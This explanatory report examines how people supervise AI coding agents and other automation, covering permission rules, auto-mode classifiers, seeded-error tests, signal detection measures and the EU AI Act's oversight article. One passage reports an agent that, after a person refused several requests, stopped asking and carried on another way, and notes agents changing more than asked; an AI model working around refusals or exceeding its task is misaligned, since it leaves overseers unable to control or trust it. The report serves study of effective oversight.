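| Written rules | Prompts for anything under an "ask" rule | Harmful actions that no rule covers |
| Hold changes until the end | One list of changes | Leaked secrets, and damage that looks intentional |

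Approving a plan saves the most reading while leaving a person in charge of the goal. It should work best for goal conflicts, such as a misunderstood request. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65 per cent said that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54 per cent said that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. A supervisor could often spot either problem in a plan. But 51 per cent had stepped in because the agent changed more than they had asked, a problem that a sensible plan wouldn't reveal.

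People may trust an agent's plan too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. A designer could reduce this risk by having the plan list the files that the agent may change, and having separate software block changes to any others.

Prompting only for risky actions is a compromise. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small AI model approved the routine 90 per cent of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. In the 200-action session, that would leave 20 prompts, which would take five minutes to read instead of 50.

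As with alerts, the detection rate is the share of harmful actions that the filter sends to the supervisor multiplied by the share of those that the supervisor refuses. If a supervisor who sees every action refuses 60 per cent of the harmful ones, a filter that sends on only 83 per cent of harmful actions would lower the detection rate to about 50 per cent, unless having fewer prompts made the supervisor more careful. To keep the rate at 60 per cent, the supervisor would have to refuse about 72 per cent of the harmful actions the filter sent on. Ting Yan's second group showed no such improvement.

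Automated review goes further by letting a model make most of the decisions. Anthropic added this option to Claude Code in March 2026 as auto mode, and it is now the default on several of the company's plans. The web article *Claude Code auto mode permission classifier* reports that, by Anthropic's own measurement, auto mode wrongly approves 17 per cent of dangerous actions. Tessl's *Claude Code gets auto mode to cut approval fatigue* explains that this may happen when the user's intention is unclear or the model knows too little about the environment. A person who knows the project would be most useful in those cases.

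Anthropic says internal and external research suggests that auto mode is safer than the way people typically handle prompts. That is plausible, since a model with a 17 per cent miss rate catches more than a person who approves everything. But Anthropic has an interest in the result, and a careful engineer reviewing one risky change could do better than the model. Designers can use automated review for ordinary actions and have a person decide on the few that could do serious, permanent harm.

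Fatigue doesn't affect written rules, but people have to be willing to write them. In Ting Yan's experiment, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts. They approved 67 per cent of the excess actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw every action. The comparison isn't quite fair, because "never" rules had already blocked some actions that cautious people would have refused at a prompt. Even so, the rules group blocked fewer excess actions overall.

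Rules also fail if they prohibit commands instead of effects. A rule against the usual delete command doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits. A rule that protects a particular file, whatever command the agent uses, prevents this kind of workaround.

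Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this and keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files have changed and can undo the changes. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded, on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them.

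In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. The deletion would still appear in the list of changes at the end, but the researchers didn't test whether people would notice it there. If the agent reads a secret, holding changes back can't undo that either, so the system asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. On the 112 small tasks, the system prompted users 0.4 times per task, less than half as often as Claude Code alone.

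### More autonomy and more interruptions

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse as people use agents more. Agents produce more material than anyone can follow, so supervisors start approving without understanding. As supervisors do less of the work themselves, they gradually lose the skills and task knowledge they need to spot errors. If developers then train agents on people's approvals, the training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely.

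The last step is a warning about what could happen, not a finding. Much of the evidence for the loss of skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up.

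In Anthropic's usage data, new users let about 20 per cent of sessions run with full automatic approval, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions behind them, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a change of strategy, from approving each step (management by consent) to stepping in when something needs correcting (management by exception).

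Experienced users' more frequent interruptions per turn are reassuring only if they step in at the right moments. They may also give the agent longer jobs. If a beginner's turn contained five actions and an expert's contained fifteen, the expert would interrupt less often per action, 0.6 times per 100 actions compared with once for the beginner. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 34 per cent had stepped in because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, about half as many as had corrected a misunderstanding.

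Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programming skill seems to matter more than familiarity with the agent, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' concern about people losing their skills. Interruption rates would be more informative about supervision if Anthropic also reported how many of the agent's errors the interruptions stopped.

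## Testing whether supervisors catch errors

Most organisations can find out from software records how often their supervisors overrule a machine, but they rarely know how often the supervisors should have overruled it. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong. A supervisor who rejects exactly those 50 has the same 5 per cent rejection rate as one who rejects every twentieth proposal without reading any of them, and who would catch two or three of the errors by luck. A very low rate, such as the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse permission requests, is just as ambiguous, because the machine may make few errors or the supervisors may miss them.

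To tell these people apart, the organisation has to know which proposals are wrong. The usual method is to plant known errors, called seeded errors, among real or simulated proposals and count how many the supervisor notices in time to act.

### Running a test

For the hospital prescribing system described earlier, a simulation with invented patients is the safest place to start.

1. Choose errors from the list of conflicts, with several different examples of each kind. If every deletion in the test is a missing blood test, doctors will soon learn to look for missing blood tests. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a driving study, warns that people who keep meeting the same few failures become practised at those failures.

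2. Include cases where the system stays silent when it should have proposed something. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor several automated displays. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

3. Add correct proposals that look wrong, such as an unusually high dose that suits this particular patient. Without them, a doctor who objects to anything odd would get a perfect score. Griffiths and colleagues included 18 pairs of aircraft that came close to each other but stayed far enough apart.

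4. Make errors as rare as you can afford to, and scatter them through the whole session.

5. Test at normal load and at the load of the busiest hour, with the telephone calls and other work that doctors really have.

6. Record each decision and how long it took. Count an error caught after its deadline as a miss, and count false rejections too.

7. Give the same cases to doctors without the machine, and work out how many decisions would be correct if nobody checked the machine.

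A third level of workload is worth adding if there is time, because two levels can't show whether detection time rises steadily with workload. *Lessons Lost*, a review of research on detecting failures, describes a 1977 experiment in which 15 professional pilots made simulated landings with different amounts of automatic control and wind. Stronger turbulence raised their workload and slowed their detection of failures, but detection time didn't rise steadily with workload across the whole experiment.

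Testers should report results separately for each kind of error. Some kinds are much easier to catch than others, so a tester could raise or lower a combined average just by changing the mix of errors.

### Comparing the person, the machine and both together

An experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology shows why the last step in the procedure matters. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair while recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and answering a signal. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 had one that diagnosed the fault for them. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

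| | Correct on all 19 faults | Correct on the fault that the aid got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 95% | 0% |
| Students alone | About 91% | 93% |
| Students with the aid | About 98% | 57% |

Students with the aid did better overall than unaided students or the aid alone. But when the aid misdiagnosed a fault, 18 of the 42 followed it, though all but one of the unaided students diagnosed that fault correctly. Without the unaided group, a tester might have concluded that the fault was hard to diagnose.

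According to the click records, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a test that checked only whether supervisors opened the right readings would have passed those 11. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six hadn't checked everything, four had looked at all the readings but couldn't report them correctly, and only one had seen the contradiction, remembered it and followed the aid anyway. Asking straight away takes little effort, and designers can use the answers to decide whether to make the evidence easier to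 reach or harder to overlook. Because the questions also alert the supervisor, it is best to ask them at the end of a session.

### The first error is the hardest to catch

That second experiment, with 88 students, mainly examined what happens once people have seen the aid fail. Half of the students received their first wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and 20 per cent of them followed it. The other half had already received one at the start, and only 5 per cent of them followed the later one.

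Seeing the aid fail early had a lasting effect on how students worked. Over four half-hour blocks, students who had seen it fail at the start checked 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent for those who hadn't. The first group's trust in the aid gradually recovered as it kept being right, but they went on checking. All the students had heard in training that the aid could be wrong, so the warning alone didn't have the same effect as seeing it fail.

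Schutte and colleagues found a similar change in a NASA simulator, where 60 non-pilots flew the last five minutes of a landing twice. Each time, something was on the runway that shouldn't have been there. Seventy per cent missed it on the first landing and fifty per cent on the second.

Most tests average over many errors, which hides how often supervisors miss the first one. Suppose supervisors catch 80 per cent of first errors and 95 per cent of later ones, roughly as the Berlin students did. In a test with ten errors per person, the average detection rate would be about 94 per cent. If the real machine makes one serious error a year, 80 per cent is the better estimate, and even that may be too high, because participants in a test have some reason to expect errors. Testers should report the detection rate for first errors separately.

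Some researchers have avoided the problem by using only one failure. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) used tracking, fuel and engine-monitoring tasks much like those in the gauge-watching experiment. People doing all three at once were worse at noticing the single failure of the automated engine monitoring than at noticing engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves. More of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes of the half-hour session than in the last ten. People who only had to monitor the engines did equally well early and late. A short test, or one with all its errors near the start, will therefore overstate how well busy supervisors catch errors.

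People's expectations affect whether they catch errors, as does their past experience. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) gave participants in a simulated air traffic control task different instructions about how reliable the automation would be. The automation failed once, and participants were better at catching the failure when the instructions had led them to expect low reliability. Telling doctors that a session is a test of whether they can spot errors probably has a similar effect, so it's better to describe it as an ordinary session on the system and explain afterwards. If supervisors must know the purpose in advance, the result will be closer to their best performance than to their usual performance.

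A test with a single failure gives only one result per person, and it can't show how a supervisor performs across different kinds of error.

### Hiding test errors in real work

People miss more errors when errors are rare, and not only because the first one surprises them. In a laboratory experiment, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. A realistic test therefore needs rare errors, which makes it very long. If one proposal in 200 is wrong and each takes 30 seconds to check, a test with 80 errors would require 16,000 proposals and about 133 hours of checking.

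Airports test screeners while they work, using software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software displays a message that it was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again without it. If the screener misses it, the software displays a message saying so. The tests take very little time, and over months they produce a record of each screener's performance under real queues and boredom.

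Screeners know that the software is running, but they don't know which bag will be the next test. This gives some protection against people behaving well only while someone watches. Screeners may still come to recognise the fictional pictures if the collection is small or the added objects look slightly artificial, so new pictures are needed regularly. Seeded drug errors would also need to be renewed regularly.

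Seeding errors also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people are more likely to catch errors when errors are more common. Suppose a prescribing system makes one dangerous error in 1,000 proposals, and the hospital adds five more. Doctors now see six times as many errors as the machine alone would make, and the measured detection rate applies to those conditions. While the seeding continues, it also helps doctors catch the real error. But if the hospital stops seeding because the detection rate is good, it can no longer rely on that rate.

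Live seeding needs precautions that a simulation doesn't. Separate software must block any seeded error that the doctor approves, so that no patient receives the wrong drug. The doctor must find out at once, before basing other decisions on the error, and the hospital should suspend seeding during emergencies. Managers should be careful about using the results to discipline doctors. A doctor who fears a reprimand for every miss can avoid one by rejecting anything slightly unusual, which would delay treatment for many patients.

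Seeded errors test whether people notice individual mistakes, but a machine can also get worse gradually, for example after its maker updates it. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* suggests a way to measure whether people notice such a decline. It reanalyses data from a 2026 experiment in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The measure is how far the aid's reliability has to fall, within a given period of monitoring, before a person has a 50 per cent chance of reporting a failure. A hospital could run the same test by slowly raising the error rate in a simulation. It would be wise to have software track the machine's error rate as well, because a person who sees a few dozen cases a day has little chance of noticing a fall in reliability from 99 to 97 per cent.

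### Seeing less well or objecting less readily

A supervisor can miss errors because they look much like correct proposals, or because the supervisor has doubts but doesn't object. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, can separate these two causes. It assumes that every proposal seems wrong to the supervisor to some degree. Wrong proposals seem more wrong on average, but the impression varies, so some correct proposals seem more wrong than some errors. The supervisor objects whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold.

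Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and correct proposals, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold lies halfway between the two averages, and positive when the supervisor is more reluctant to object. If *H* is the detection rate and *F* the share of correct proposals that the supervisor rejects, then

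*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, 80 per cent of a bell curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above its average, so *z*(80%) is 0.84. In most spreadsheets, the NORM.S.INV function does the conversion.

Suppose three doctors take the same test.

| | Maya | Tom | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
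| Errors caught (*H*) | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct proposals rejected (*F*) | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *z*(*F*) | −1.04 | −1.64 | −1.04 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.88 | 1.90 | 1.29 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Tom catches far fewer errors than Maya, but he is just as good at telling wrong proposals from correct ones. He is more reluctant to reject proposals, perhaps because each rejection means filling in a form or phoning a colleague who dislikes interruptions. Priya catches as many errors as Tom but rejects three times as many correct proposals, so she is worse than he is at telling wrong proposals from correct ones. More time or a better display might help her, but would help Tom less unless rejecting proposals also became easier.

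If 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, Maya catches 10 more errors than Tom in every 1,000 proposals but makes 95 more false rejections. Tom should therefore adopt her threshold only if a missed error is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false rejection. That is probably true for a dangerous drug, but probably not for a change in the time of a vitamin tablet.

Machines have the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an automated mine-detection aid with two settings. At one setting, it missed 11 of 50 mines and raised 6 false alarms on 50 images without a mine. At the other, it missed 5 and raised 12 false alarms. Both settings were right 83 per cent of the time and had a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2, so a buyer could not tell from either figure which setting missed more mines.

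Calculating sensitivity (*d′*) and the threshold for reporting an error (*c*) at normal and peak load can help explain why people detect fewer errors when they are busy. If *d′* drops, they are probably gathering less evidence, as the hurried luggage screeners did. If only *c* rises, they may be seeing as much as before but avoiding the work that a rejection creates. Rarity seems to affect mostly *c*. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that people who seldom saw a target became less willing to report one, with little loss of sensitivity.

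The method's simple formulas assume that impressions vary equally for wrong and correct proposals, which may not be true. They also can't usefully describe a doctor who never looked at half of the proposals, because the doctor formed no impression of those to compare with a threshold. A score of exactly 0 or 100 per cent has no *z* value. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so that 20 errors caught out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

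### How many errors a test needs

If supervisors catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, the measured detection rate is 75 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for chance, runs from about 63 to 84 per cent, so a manager who needs at least 80 per cent can't tell from this test whether the supervisors are good enough. Even supervisors who catch all 60 could be missing up to about 5 per cent of errors in the long run.

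Comparing two conditions takes more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop from 80 per cent at normal load to 60 per cent at peak load, using the usual 5 per cent standard of significance, a tester needs about 80 errors in each condition. The calculation for rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

which here gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or 78.5. A drop from 80 to 70 per cent would need about 290 errors per condition. Many experiments on supervision are far smaller than this, so when one of them finds no significant effect of workload, the effect may still be large enough to matter.

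These numbers are right only if the results are independent, which they aren't if a few people supply all of them. Eight doctors who each see ten errors produce 80 results, but some doctors catch more errors than others, so results from the same doctor tend to be alike. If those results have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the 80 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 42 independent results. With ten errors each, the hospital would need 16 doctors per condition to get the equivalent of 80. It would need fewer if the same doctors worked under both loads, because each would be compared with themselves.

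Each supervisor can meet a first error only once, so testers can't make up for a small sample by giving each person more trials. To find out whether peak load lowers first-error detection from 80 to 60 per cent, they need about 80 supervisors in each condition. Few hospitals can spare that many. The others could pool results with hospitals that use the same system, or ask its maker to run the test.

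Whoever runs the test should set the pass mark beforehand, based on how many missed errors the organisation can accept. It's tempting to lower the mark after a disappointing score, such as 63 per cent.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight compulsory for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, as adopted, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations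 using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision, no maximum workload and no detection rate, and it doesn't require seeded errors. A regulator might well decide that 1.2 seconds per case, the average for Cigna's doctors, isn't effective oversight, but the article contains no figure that would determine this.

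Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that effective supervisors need enough power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. If the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the supervisor would lack self-control, even with a good stop button. A seeded test can check much of this, because a supervisor who lacks knowledge or can't stay attentive will miss errors. The organisation has to test separately whether pressing the button stops the machine. Sterz and colleagues also report that critics of oversight rules have called for evidence that people can supervise a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

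The requirement doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Aviation has its own rules, but regulators must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components in aircraft.

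Official guidance could still supply the missing numbers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. Under the July amendment, those later guidelines must still cover how Articles 8 to 15 apply, including Article 14, but the amendment doesn't require the Commission to include a test of time or workload.
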